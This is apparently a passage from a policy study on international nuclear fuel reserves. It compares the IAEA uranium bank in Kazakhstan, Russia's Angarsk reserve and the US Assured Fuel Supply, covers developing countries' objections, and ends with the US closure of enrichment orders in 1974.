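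The value of international control depends on which supplier the buyer fears will cut it off. The United States may be glad to open its reserve to a buyer cut off by Russia, but there is almost no chance it would do so for a buyer that it had cut off itself or persuaded its allies to cut off. International control is therefore worth most to governments that distrust Washington or the Western suppliers as a group. Those governments are also the least likely to accept an American promise as a reason not to enrich uranium.

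### Who made the case

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953 that governments give uranium to an international agency to store and distribute for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened four years later, but Congress preferred to supply American partners directly, and the agency did not become the bank Eisenhower had described. Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general, revived the idea in 2003. Tariq Rauf (2015), who coordinated the agency's work on fuel assurances from 2003 to 2012, counts about a dozen proposals from governments and others over the next four years.

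ElBaradei convened an expert group with members from 26 countries, which in 2005 proposed five approaches, including a supply guarantee with IAEA participation. He wanted fixed, apolitical criteria, which would let a government check in advance whether it qualified instead of guessing how another government would feel about it in a crisis.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered money to put this into practice. In September 2006 its co-chairmen, the former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner, promised $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a stock that the IAEA would own, provided that other donors gave $100 million and the IAEA's board approved the plan. Nunn argued that the danger from weapons material would pass a tipping point if every country interested in nuclear power also chose to enrich uranium, and that the stock would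 give countries an alternative.

Kazakhstan told the IAEA in May 2009 that it "could consider" hosting a bank and formally offered a site in July 2011. Its national company, Kazatomprom, mines more uranium than any other producer but relies on plants abroad for enrichment. Kazakhstan could therefore store fuel for buyers who might fear refusal by an enricher, without being an enricher itself.

### The IAEA bank at Ust-Kamenogorsk

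Collecting the money took two and a half years. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, lists a further $400,000 from Kazakhstan, which also provides the storage. Nearly two-thirds of the roughly $150 million came from the American government and one American organisation. The donors, however, have no vote on releases.

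The IAEA's board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, with 28 countries in favour and none against. The agency then needed almost three and a half years to negotiate with Kazakhstan. Rauf blames the long talks on both sides' inexperience and the agency's own demands. The two signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015, and it took effect on 31 January 2017. The bank received its first uranium in October 2019, though planners had hoped to open it by the end of 2014.

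That delivery consisted of 32 cylinders from the French company Orano. Another 28 cylinders arrived from Kazatomprom on 10 December 2019 and completed the stock. The IAEA describes the stock as 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride (UF6). JAEA counts the 90 tonnes as uranium alone, which fits the capacity of the 60 cylinders better and makes the figure comparable with the 230 tonnes of the AFS.

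In January 2010 the agency's staff expected $150 million to buy only 60 to 80 tonnes. The agency signed the purchase contracts in 2018, after the price of enrichment had collapsed, which is probably why the money bought more. According to Jawerth's IAEA article *Fully Stocked and Operational*, 90 tonnes is normally enough for the whole core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or for three reloads. At the 38 tonnes per reload that the Department of Energy assumes for the AFS, it would cover a little over two.

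The bank is in a separate building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk (Oskemen), in eastern Kazakhstan. The host agreement, whose text is in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), gives the IAEA legal possession and control of the uranium. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it, and may not obstruct its movement. Local staff and officials need the director general's consent to enter, except for regulatory inspections, routine work that the agency has ordered, and emergencies. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage. These terms give the agency much firmer control than the Department of Energy has over most of the AFS, which is part of Westinghouse's working inventory.

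### Who opens the bank

A government applies to the IAEA on behalf of its power plant. The IAEA lists five conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the plant's supply of low-enriched uranium (LEU).
- The country cannot get LEU from the market, from another government or by any other means.
- In its latest annual report on safeguards, the IAEA concluded that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material.
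- The board is not considering any issue about safeguards in that country.
- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will cover the LEU it receives.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the conditions. He keeps the board informed but does not need its vote, so governments that dislike the applicant have no formal way to block a particular sale. This is the main difference from the American procedure, which lets the government weigh its other interests. The agency's conditions still require judgement, especially about whether circumstances are exceptional, but the director general does not work for a supplier's government.

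The buyer may use the uranium only to make fuel for the plant that lost its supply, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees. Rauf considers these terms tougher than any national export controls. The buyer must also pay the full cost of replacing the uranium before it leaves the bank. This keeps the bank full, but means the buyer must pay the market price even in a crisis. If all 90 tonnes are at an assay of 4.95%, replacing them would take about 700,000 separative work units (SWU). At the average spot price for 2024, the enrichment alone would cost about $122 million, most of what donors gave for the whole project.

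Read strictly, the second condition could require an applicant to try the American reserve first, because a purchase from the AFS might count as a supply from another government, or at least as one of the "other means". The Department of Energy's strictest wording, from 2024, could in turn send the applicant back to the IAEA. The department said in 2011 that it meant the AFS to complement the international bank, but neither side has published an order in which buyers should approach them. A country that wants the bank because it distrusts the United States is unlikely to want to apply to Washington first.

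### Strings on the uranium

An agency that owns the uranium in a fuel bank may still need another government's permission to release it. Countries that export nuclear material often keep a right, which officials call a flag, to approve any later transfer. A country with a flag on the bank's uranium could veto its release, and the buyer would again depend on a supplier's government.

ElBaradei said in 2009 that the IAEA would buy LEU only if it came without conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier governments then argued that the agency would have to respect their consent rights. The agency's staff refused, and could point out that Russia had already authorized the IAEA to pass on Russian uranium from the reserve at Angarsk. The model contract for buyers still mentions the agency's obligations to the countries where the uranium originated or was processed. Rauf interprets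 these as obligations under the IAEA's own statute and criteria, not national export rules, and an internal agency note from 2012 gives the same interpretation.

Rauf nevertheless urged suppliers in 2015 not to insist on a right to consent to releases. He also complained that the agency's staff had cited confidentiality when members asked about procurement. When the IAEA (2019) announced the French delivery, it did not say whether the contract contained such a right, and it did not say so about the second delivery either. The case for international control depends on this, because a consent right would restore the veto that the bank was supposed to remove.

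John Ritch, who headed the World Nuclear Association, raised a broader doubt when the board approved the bank. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said that nobody had explained why other governments would refuse fuel to a country that kept its commitments, or why that country would then turn to the same governments through the IAEA. If the bank's uranium carries no flags, this objection is partly answered, because the agency has already bought the uranium and no supplier has to deliver anything when a buyer applies. The objection is harder to answer when the supplier still holds the fuel.

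### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia offered such an arrangement in June 2007. The IAEA's board approved it in November 2009, a year before it approved the agency's own bank, and ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, signed the agreement with the state nuclear company Rosatom on 29 March 2010. Russia had the full stock in place by the end of that year. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* lists the stock as 120 tonnes of LEU, enriched to as much as 4.95%. It is at Angarsk in Siberia, in a store belonging to an enrichment venture that Rosatom controls and other countries hold shares in.

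World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* lists the stock at 123 tonnes, with assays from 2% to 4.95% and only 40 tonnes at the top of that range. A reactor that needs 4.95% fuel could therefore use about a third of the stock as it is, or roughly one reload.

Russia paid for the uranium, which the IAEA valued at about $250 million in March 2010, and pays for storage, security and inspections. A country in need applies to the IAEA, whose director general checks the country's safeguards record and can act without a board vote. The buyer then pays the agency the spot price. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, Russia sends the uranium to the port of St Petersburg and transfers ownership to the IAEA there. The agency immediately passes ownership to the buyer and pays Russia, which uses the money to refill the reserve.

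The reserve is only for political cut-offs. A country whose supplier has a technical breakdown or a commercial dispute does not qualify, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010). The design thus addresses what supporters of international control fear most, and takes the decision about who deserves fuel away from Moscow. But the uranium is Russian property on Russian soil until it reaches the quay at St Petersburg, and Russian staff have to load and move it.

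### What the Angarsk promise is worth since 2022

Bellona (2026), an environmental organisation that follows Russia's nuclear industry, writes that the war against Ukraine has greatly changed the political environment Rosatom works in. The effect on the reserve differs from buyer to buyer.

For some Western buyers, Russian supply is now the problem a reserve should solve. The Swedish power company Vattenfall stopped all planned Russian deliveries on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the WISE Uranium Project. In April 2023 Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and France agreed to move away from Russian nuclear fuel. A stock in Siberia would not help these buyers, even if the IAEA released it impartially.

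A country that Western governments had cut off could probably buy commercially from Rosatom, the world's largest enricher. Russia's reserve might still help such a country if it wanted to go through the IAEA instead of dealing directly with Moscow, or if Rosatom had sold all its output. The reserve would add little to what Russia already offers its customers.

The hardest case is a buyer that Russia has cut off. After refusing the buyer's regular order, Russia would have to release fuel for the same buyer at the IAEA's request. Its agreement obliges it to do so, and a refusal would damage Rosatom's reputation with every customer. Rosatom seems to value that reputation, or at least the income, since it was still supplying American power companies in 2025, the fourth year of the war. But those sales earned Russia money under contracts it wanted to keep, whereas a request for fuel from the Angarsk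 reserve would come after the Kremlin had decided to do without a sale. If Russia refused, the IAEA could report the breach but could not take the uranium itself.

Russia has not broken its promise, because no country is known to have asked for fuel under it. NTI noted in March 2010 that no country had signed an agreement to receive fuel from the reserve, and there is no public record of a delivery since. The promise is probably worth most to a country on good terms with Russia that fears Western pressure, although such a country needs it least.

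### Guarantees and plants without a national stockpile

Britain proposed a guarantee that needs no stored uranium. Under its Nuclear Fuel Assurance, the supplier country's government promises the buyer's government not to interrupt enrichment "for non-commercial reasons" (quoted in AFP 2011). The buyer must meet criteria set by the IAEA's board, which approved the plan on 10 March 2011 by 26 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

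The guarantee can cover far more fuel than a bank can. A stock of 90 tonnes runs out after a few reloads, but a promise to honour a contract protects every delivery under it, perhaps for decades, and costs almost nothing to maintain. However, the buyer still relies on the supplier's government to keep its word, which is what supporters of an international bank object to. Britain would be breaking a formal commitment if it imposed a political embargo, and other customers would notice. That discourages an embargo but doesn't rule one out. The guarantee also doesn't protect a buyer whose contract is with an enricher in a country that has made no such promise.

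Germany proposed going further and taking a whole plant out of national hands. Under its Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project, a host country would give up control over a piece of land, the IAEA would supervise it, and a group of interested countries would pay for a commercial enrichment plant there. The IAEA, not the host, would decide on exports. The plant could supply customers year after year, so it would avoid the size limit of a fuel bank, and no single government could stop its supplies by refusing a licence. Rauf similarly concludes that real security requires putting all enrichment and reprocessing plants under multilateral control.

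No country has hosted a plant of this kind. Enrichment prices were falling at the time, and commercial companies with existing sites were postponing projects. The group would also have needed an enricher willing to install its centrifuges at a site where it had little control. Prices have since recovered, but even Urenco needs until 2032 to expand a site it already runs. A group of governments starting without land or a technology partner would surely need longer.

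An earlier plan, the "Concept for a Multilateral Mechanism for Reliable Access to Nuclear Fuel", combined several kinds of protection. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States put it forward in June 2006, according to the US National Academies. Buyers would rely first on their ordinary contracts. If a supplier stopped deliveries for reasons unrelated to proliferation, other suppliers would step in after the IAEA had checked the buyer's record. Reserves of LEU, held by governments or the IAEA, would be the last resort.

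The second layer would have been the most useful, because the six governments had authority over the companies that now hold more than 80% of the world's enrichment capacity. But it required the governments to cooperate and to approve exports to a customer that one of them had just refused. Since 2022, Russia and the other five have been unlikely to run such a scheme together. Their hostility also makes an embargo by all six less likely, so a buyer willing to deal with either side may be safer than in 2006, even without a formal mechanism.

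### The three reserves side by side

The table compares the stocks that exist. The AFS quantity is the size that the Department of Energy planned in 2011.

| | AFS | IAEA bank | Angarsk reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US Department of Energy | IAEA | Russia, until the uranium reaches St Petersburg |
| Place | Columbia, South Carolina | Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan | Angarsk, Russia |
| Quantity of LEU | About 230 tonnes at 4.95% | 90 tonnes, up to 4.95% | About 120 tonnes, from 2% to 4.95% |
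| Who decides | Secretary of Energy; the State Department must approve foreign use | IAEA director general | IAEA director general; Russia must then deliver |
| Who is eligible | American companies, for reactors at home or in countries with "good nonproliferation credentials" | IAEA members with comprehensive safeguards and no open safeguards issue | IAEA members with the same safeguards record, if the cut-off is political |
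| Price | Market price on delivery | Full cost of replacing the LEU | Spot price |
| Recorded use | One application, withdrawn | No requests | None known |

The entry for the IAEA bank comes from the operator of the Ulba plant, which said that nobody had requested the uranium since the bank began operating in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The Times of Central Asia also gave the stock as 90 tonnes in 2026, which is consistent with that account. International control has therefore brought no more customers than American control. This is weak evidence about which kind of reserve governments trust more, because each is a last resort for an event that has rarely or never happened.

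### Getting the uranium out of Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has no sea coast. The nearest port, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail through Russia, and the alternative route runs east through China. The IAEA has transit agreements with both countries. Under the agreement with Russia, which Rosatom signed in June 2015, Russia may not restrict, tax or interfere with the agency's LEU and must ensure that it arrives on time.

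Both deliveries in 2019 depended on Russia. The French cylinders went by lorry to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan, which took more than four weeks. Kazatomprom's uranium came from Kazakh mines, but a Russian plant enriched it, according to the IAEA (2019). The agency's project manager said the first journey had given the agency confidence in the route. No delivery to the bank has yet used the route through China. A buyer in dispute with Moscow would need either Russian permission for the train or the route through China, whose state company also sells enrichment.

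The legal protection of the uranium in transit is also uncertain. Rauf expected a buyer to take ownership of the uranium and responsibility for it at the Ulba plant, because the IAEA did not want the liability. The host agreement protects the agency's property, and Rauf describes the Russian agreement as covering LEU that the agency owns. If the buyer owns the cylinders when the train leaves, those protections might not apply on the most vulnerable part of the journey. Much would depend on the sale contract.

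The journey also takes time to arrange, because the host agreement requires the IAEA to give Kazakhstan a list of any property at least 90 days before exporting it. If the shipment then took as long as the French delivery, the uranium would reach a fabricator after about four months. Most reactor owners could rely on their own stocks for that long, but an owner that applied only after running down its stocks could not.

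### Dependence on the host

The IAEA has no police or soldiers to defend its uranium bank in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security at the site, licenses the operator and can enter without permission in an emergency. If Kazakhstan broke the agreement, the agency could take the dispute to three arbitrators, or give a year's notice and move the bank abroad at Kazakhstan's expense. Either process would be slow for a buyer who needed fuel that season.

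Kazakhstan has little to gain from a breach, because it sells uranium to customers around the world and has made the bank part of its diplomatic standing. It has also become more closely involved with the IAEA. In May 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). The greater risk may be outside pressure, since Kazakhstan relies on Russia to enrich uranium and carry its cargo.

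The host agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically unless one side gives notice at least a year before the end. The first term ends on 31 January 2027, so notice was due by the end of January 2026. Kazakhstan and the IAEA agreed on a plan for cooperation from 2026 to 2036, and neither has announced that it wants to leave, so the bank should be able to stay in Kazakhstan until 2037. The donors' money is supposed to cover its costs until 2036.

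### How the board can still matter

The board does not vote on individual sales, but it can affect who qualifies. A country loses access to the IAEA bank while the board is considering a safeguards issue about it. All the main supplier governments were among the board's 35 members when it voted on the fuel plans. If one of them cut off a customer and accused it of cheating, it could also raise the accusation at the board. If the board took it up, the customer would lose access to the bank as well.

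Supporters of the bank can reply that this is how it ought to work. The agency should not send fuel to a country that may be hiding a weapons programme, and an accusation about safeguards has to concern nuclear material and inspections, which the agency's inspectors can check. The condition does not cover disputes over trade, human rights or alliances. However, it would have made Iran, the main concern when governments were debating these plans, ineligible after the board found it non-compliant in 2005. India is not eligible either, because it has put only some of its reactors under safeguards.

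Politics also shaped what the board would approve. In the 2009 vote on Angarsk, eight members, among them Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, opposed the plan because they feared for their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A year later, no member voted against the IAEA bank. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports that American officials had lobbied hard, some opponents had left the board, and some governments had objected mainly to being rushed over Angarsk.

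The agency's plan also let countries receive fuel without giving up the right to develop their own fuel cycle. Unlike the original American offer of 2005, the bank would therefore stay open to a country that built an enrichment plant. This made the bank acceptable to more governments, but left only the non-proliferation benefit Nunn described, that a country with a dependable backup may choose not to build a plant.

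### Ninety tonnes

The market supplies more than 380 reloads a year, by Rauf's count, and the IAEA bank holds three. Even with the AFS and Angarsk, the reserves come to about 440 tonnes, or some 15 reloads of the size he assumes. The agency kept its bank small partly because it had promised members not to distort the market. No international stock of this size could help if a large enricher failed.

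A State Department official told Horner in 2010 that the bank was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out". In a country with one reactor, 90 tonnes would last more than four years at the 21 tonnes a year that the average American reactor uses. A government withholding fuel to force such a country to change its policy would have to keep up the embargo for that long, plus however long the country's own stocks lasted, before the reactor had to shut down.

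The IAEA's fuel bank works for one country at a time. If a supplier's government cut off three small customers together, each could get about 30 tonnes, enough for less than a year and a half of operation, and the bank could refill only as fast as the IAEA could buy on the market. The agency's published conditions don't rank eligible applicants. The director general would have to choose, and governments that had accepted the bank because its rules were apolitical would be relying on his discretion.

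## The case that fuel reserves add little

In a June statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, the G-77 (2009), the main bloc of developing countries, argued that an IAEA fuel bank with so many unsolved problems would bring "very little added value" to members. Developing countries suspected the sponsors of trying to steer them away from enrichment. Three years earlier, the fuel industry had also been unenthusiastic about government reserves, because companies thought that competition, contracts and stocks already protected their customers against almost every risk except political ones.

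### The right in Article IV

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries may have nuclear weapons and all other members promise not to acquire them. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for countries that keep this promise. It does not mention enrichment. Many developing countries argue that the right covers it, so a scheme that supplies fuel only to countries without enrichment asks them to trade away a right they already have.

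South Africa's energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, made this argument at an IAEA meeting in September 2006 (*Statement by Ms Buyelwa Sonjica*, 2006). She recalled a 1970s proposal to guarantee fuel only to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. She thought such plans had failed because of the politics of the time, a market that already met demand, and governments' unwillingness to give up control of their own plants. She opposed any precondition that would "even hint" at giving up the right to enrich and reprocess, and she feared a new cartel of suppliers.

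She had reason to be suspicious. The American offer of 2005 was for countries that gave up both enrichment and reprocessing, and the nuclear industry's 2006 plan had a similar condition. By 2010 the sponsors of the IAEA bank had dropped the condition from their plan. American policy also moved away from it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, countries could join the American-led Global Nuclear Energy Partnership without forgoing enrichment or reprocessing plants.

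Dropping the condition did not satisfy the G-77. In 2009 it had objected to any plan that would discourage countries from enriching, and it refused to accept that enrichment was a "sensitive" technology. IAEA staff replied that the agency's own board had listed enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive technologies when it set rules for technical aid. Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative gave a more practical reason for caution, saying that a later government may misuse a plant its country built for honest purposes.

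The group also doubted that a reserve would release fuel when a buyer needed it. A government that stopped deliveries could blame a technical or commercial problem, and its customer would then not qualify for a reserve that covered only political cut-offs. The IAEA bank's final conditions partly address this, since they require exceptional circumstances regardless of who caused them. The Russian reserve at Angarsk still covers only political refusals.

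The group also objected to the rule that excludes a country while the board is considering a safeguards report about it. It said some past reports had responded to mere allegations. Harvey replies in *From Theory to Reality* (2011) that a majority of the board could reject a spurious accusation. The buyer would remain shut out until the board did so.

Egypt, which is building its first power reactors with Rosatom, still makes the Article IV argument. In a statement on peaceful uses, Egypt (2024) said that supply conditions beyond a comprehensive safeguards agreement are inconsistent with the treaty, and that the states imposing them also cooperate with countries that never joined it. The American Assured Fuel Supply (AFS) would probably not meet Egypt's standard, because it requires "good nonproliferation credentials", a term that has no published definition and leaves room for further conditions.

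### How the board voted

The board voted on three plans between November 2009 and March 2011. The table shows every member that voted against a plan, abstained or was absent at least once, except Azerbaijan, which missed the first vote and later said it would have voted in favour. The table combines Horner's lists with AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011).

| Member | Angarsk reserve, 2009 | IAEA bank, 2010 | British guarantee, 2011 |
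|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Against | Absent | Absent |
| Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia | Against | Not on the board | Not on the board |
| India, Kenya | Abstained | For | For |
| Turkey | Abstained | Not on the board | Not on the board |
| Ecuador, Tunisia | Not on the board | Abstained | Abstained |
| Peru | For | For | Abstained |
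| Singapore | Not on the board | For | Abstained |
| **Whole board: for, against, abstained** | **23, 8, 3** | **28, 0, 6** | **26, 0, 8** |

None of the eight original opponents ever voted for a plan. Three left the board, and the other five abstained or stayed away. The disappearance of "no" votes therefore reflects milder opposition more than a change of mind.

Developing countries did not all oppose the fuel bank, however. On the day of the 2010 vote, South Africa's ambassador read out the *Statement of the G77 and China during the IAEA Board of Governors* (2010), which asked for much more discussion before any decision. Ten members of the group voted for the bank anyway, including Jordan, Kenya, Niger and the United Arab Emirates, and six abstained.

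Several of the most persistent objectors had their own nuclear industries to protect. Rauf lists Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan among the countries with small enrichment plants, and the news agency Trend noted after the vote that South Africa had once run one. Argentina's nuclear companies feared that a bank would disrupt fuel markets to their disadvantage, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *Argentina Sees Fuel Bank Proposal As Interesting*. In 2006 a South African official told American diplomats that his country would look at enrichment strictly in economic terms, according to another cable on Scoop.

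A fuel bank has little to offer a government that wants to sell enrichment. But Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had no enrichment industry and also voted against the Angarsk reserve, so commercial interest can't explain all the opposition. The votes suggest that the objection about rights mattered to governments with very different programmes, but that a fair number of possible customers were willing to accept a backup on the terms offered in 2010.

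### The industry's case for the market

No supply disruption had ever caused a reactor to lose any electricity output, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2006). The association cited four recent disruptions: interruptions in conversion, a fire at a major Australian producer's plant, a flood at a large Canadian mine, and bad weather that delayed Russian exports. Buyers got through all four by ordinary commercial means. Most keep stocks, buy from several suppliers, and have some flexibility in their contracts.

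A government reserve is small next to the stocks that reactor owners hold. Producing the 230 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the American Assured Fuel Supply would take about 6 million pounds of uranium concentrate, or 5% of what American reactor owners held at the end of 2025.

How much a reserve is worth depends on how likely a cut-off is. A paper from Georgia Tech treats that risk as a hidden cost of foreign fuel, which can tip a country towards making its own. In symbols, importing is cheaper as long as

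p + qL < c

Here p is the yearly price of imported enrichment, q is the chance of a cut-off in any year, L is the loss a cut-off would cause, and c is the yearly cost of enriching at home. A reserve reduces q or L but not c, which is high for a small country because enrichment gets cheaper with scale.

Enrichment for a large reactor costs about $24 million a year at the average spot price for 2024. If the reactor's electricity sells for $50 a megawatt-hour, a year's output is worth roughly $400 million. Suppose the owner would lose a full year of output in a cut-off. If the annual risk of a cut-off is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $0.4 million a year, and a reserve could save no more than that. If the risk is one in twenty, the expected loss is $20 million a year, almost as much as the enrichment costs, and a dependable reserve would be valuable. The industry thinks the risk is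 close to zero, but a government on poor terms with its suppliers may reasonably disagree.

The industry's record doesn't settle who is right, because the four tests were accidents or technical problems. In each, the sellers still wanted to sell and no government forbade a delivery. The association also wrote when Western buyers could turn to Russia's plants as an alternative, which many no longer want to do.

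The association itself treated political refusals as a separate problem. Under its plan, an enricher or customer would tell the IAEA that a contract had stopped for political reasons. The agency would check the customer's safeguards record and the facts of the case, then call on the other enrichers to supply the missing enrichment in equal shares. Their governments would promise in advance to allow the exports, and IAEA members would promise not to retaliate against the companies. Government stocks would be used only if the enrichers could not deliver.

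Customers would have qualified only if their country had promised not to develop, build or operate enrichment plants. The companies wanted the condition that Sonjica rejected, which would benefit them because a country that gives up enrichment remains a customer. The working group's chairman came from Urenco, and its members included people from the main Russian, French and American enrichment businesses.

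The association's main demand about government stocks was that they not compete with ordinary supply. It wanted no subsidies and no releases for technical or economic disruptions. The fear is that a government selling cheaply or in large amounts would push prices down and discourage companies from investing in the plants that make a reserve unnecessary. Buying uranium to fill a reserve has the opposite effect, because it leaves less for other customers.

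The AFS avoids most of these problems because it charges market prices and its uranium came from weapons. The association had recommended former weapons uranium as a final backup for this reason, but it thought such a stock would add significantly to security only if a widely accepted international body, presumably the IAEA, controlled it. On that view, the AFS adds little to security because the United States owns it.

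### Why UF6 may not be enough

Developing countries and the industry agreed that fuel banks have a technical weakness because they hold uranium hexafluoride (UF6), not finished fuel assemblies. The G-77 noted in 2009 that reactor manufacturers normally own the fuel designs and fabrication methods, so a buyer could not simply take the uranium to another fabrication plant. In 2010 it said supply "can only be assured" if the bank came with a mechanism for fabrication.

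If Russia cut off a country whose only reactor is of Russian design and runs on finished assemblies bought from Russia, the country would lose its enrichment supplier and its fuel fabricator at once. The IAEA bank could replace the uranium within months, but designing, testing and licensing a new assembly could take years if no other company had one approved for that reactor. The problem has eased in the European Union but remains serious for any reactor with a single source of assemblies.

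Storing finished assemblies would solve this in principle. But the stock would have to include every type of fuel a customer might need, which the World Nuclear Association expected to be expensive. The National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers* considers storing assemblies less feasible than storing UF6. An individual reactor owner can store them more easily because it knows which ones it will need.

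Another solution is for a country to make its own fuel assemblies. South Korea does this without enriching uranium, and the National Academies see no significant proliferation concern in other countries doing the same. A reserve of UF6 is most useful to a country that makes assemblies but does not enrich. It is much less useful to a newcomer with one reactor, because a fabrication plant would make little commercial sense for it. Yet newcomers were the customers the State Department had in mind for the IAEA bank.

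The plans covered only enrichment, and they offered nothing for reactors that run on natural uranium, such as the heavy-water reactors Argentina operated. The G-77 asked, in effect, why sponsors who wanted to secure fuel would provide only for the stage they did not want others to master. Supporters can answer that a non-proliferation programme naturally concentrates on enrichment, and that market shortages at other stages have other remedies. That answer is consistent, but supporters who give it concede that the sponsors cared more about enrichment than about keeping reactors running.

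Japan had suggested a broader approach in 2006. Governments would report their stocks and capacity to the IAEA at every stage from mining to fabrication, and the agency would match spare capacity with a country that had lost its supply. Harvey thought covering fabrication might ease the suspicion that assurances were an attack on treaty rights.

### Whether a reserve has changed a decision

A reserve that is never used could still justify its cost if it persuaded a government not to enrich uranium. In 2008, before any of the reserves had opened, a joint committee of the National Academies and the Russian Academy of Sciences concluded that new assurances "may only modestly change" countries' incentives. The committee reasoned that the market was already reliable and that governments were also motivated by profit, national pride and the option of building weapons. In 2011, Harvey thought the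 effect of the new arrangements on non-proliferation remained to be seen.

To join the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, the Russian-controlled company at Angarsk, Kazakhstan and Armenia promised by June 2008 not to develop enrichment. Russia filled the fuel reserve on the same site only in 2010. Shareholders in the centre get preferential access to enrichment and a share of the profits, and the reserve offers neither. The two countries' promise is therefore evidence that shared ownership of a plant can be an incentive, but only weak evidence about fuel banks.

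The United Arab Emirates is a less clear case. In 2008 it announced that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel at home, and in 2009 it made this binding in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The agreement opened the way to American nuclear technology and exports for its first power plant. The UAE had also pledged money to the IAEA bank, so its leaders evidently saw value in a backup fuel supply, and the prospect of one may have made the promise easier. But neither the bank nor the AFS was open yet, and the UAE's legal obligation is to the United States.

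Later newcomers to nuclear power are hard to use as evidence either way. Since the reserves at Angarsk and in South Carolina opened, Belarus has started its first power reactors, and Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey have ordered theirs. None of the four has built an enrichment plant. But all bought their reactors from Rosatom, which also supplies the fuel, so a long contract with one seller could explain their choice even if the reserves had no effect.

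The most direct official support for reserves comes from a critic, Sonjica, who acknowledged in 2006 that fuel on the market, or a mechanism for reliable supply, "may well contribute" to a country's decision not to enrich. She treated the two together, so it is difficult to say how much a reserve adds when the market is working.

The academies thought that an offer to take back used fuel could influence countries far more than an assurance of fresh fuel, because a country new to nuclear power would no longer need to find its own permanent site for the waste. They reported that people in the industry had discussed take-back prices as high as $1,000 to $1,500 a kilogram, when fresh fuel cost $1,500 to $3,000. Russia already offered such a service and had agreed to take back the fuel it supplied to Iran, but many other governments would face strong opposition at home if they tried to import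 nuclear waste.

### Removing an excuse for enrichment

Supporters of reserves had a more modest aim than stopping every enrichment programme. The academies argue that a credible offer of fuel makes an enrichment plant harder to justify, without requiring any country to give up its rights. A government that turned the offer down could no longer cite fear of a cut-off as its reason, and other countries would look more closely at its motives.

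This reply answers the legal objection and partly confirms the political one. If the offer works as the academies hope, a country that exercises its right to enrich will attract more suspicion, even if its purposes are peaceful. Supporters see this as useful information about a country's intentions, while the G-77 sees it as the discouragement it complained about in 2009. The two sides disagree about whether a country should have to explain a decision to enrich, and a better-designed reserve would not resolve that.

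The reserves did least to remove the excuse for national enrichment in Iran, the case that worried their sponsors most. Iran's open safeguards issues would have shut it out of both the IAEA bank and the Angarsk reserve, so its officials could say that the offer was not open to them. Supporters could answer that Iran would qualify once it had settled the IAEA board's questions, but by then inspections and diplomacy would already have changed its policy, and access to the reserves would be a reward for that change.

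## Whether a supplier delivers when politics or home demand intervenes

An offer of fuel takes away a government's excuse for enrichment only if the government believes the fuel would arrive. For the American Assured Fuel Supply (AFS), it has to believe that American officials would release the uranium in a crisis. Some people expect that they would, citing decades of routine American deliveries, but skeptics point to the 1970s, when the United States stopped taking new orders and then withheld fuel from India and South Africa.

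A supplier's government can withhold fuel because it objects to the customer's conduct or because its own reactors need the fuel. A buyer refused over its conduct can look for a seller with different politics, but in a shortage every government with an enrichment plant may put its own power stations first. Most of the American refusals happened more than forty years ago, but American demand for government uranium is now growing.

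### The closed order book of 1974

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission enriched nearly all the reactor fuel sold outside the communist countries. It had three plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, and charged foreign customers the same price as American ones. As long as other countries trusted this arrangement, they had little reason to enrich uranium themselves.

In 1973 the commission began to require new customers to sign contracts about eight years before their first delivery. Power companies expected to build far more reactors than they eventually did, and they hurried to reserve capacity. By the summer of 1974 they had booked everything the plants could produce, and the commission stopped signing contracts. It also told some foreign customers that it would fulfill their contracts only if American reactors began to reuse plutonium, which would reduce the demand for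 enrichment. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford told Congress that the government still could not take new orders.

Brazil, one of the customers with conditional contracts, had bought its first power reactor from Westinghouse and could no longer count on American fuel for the next two. In June 1975 it agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil's military government wanted the technology anyway, so the closure was not the only cause, but it weakened the American case against the sale.

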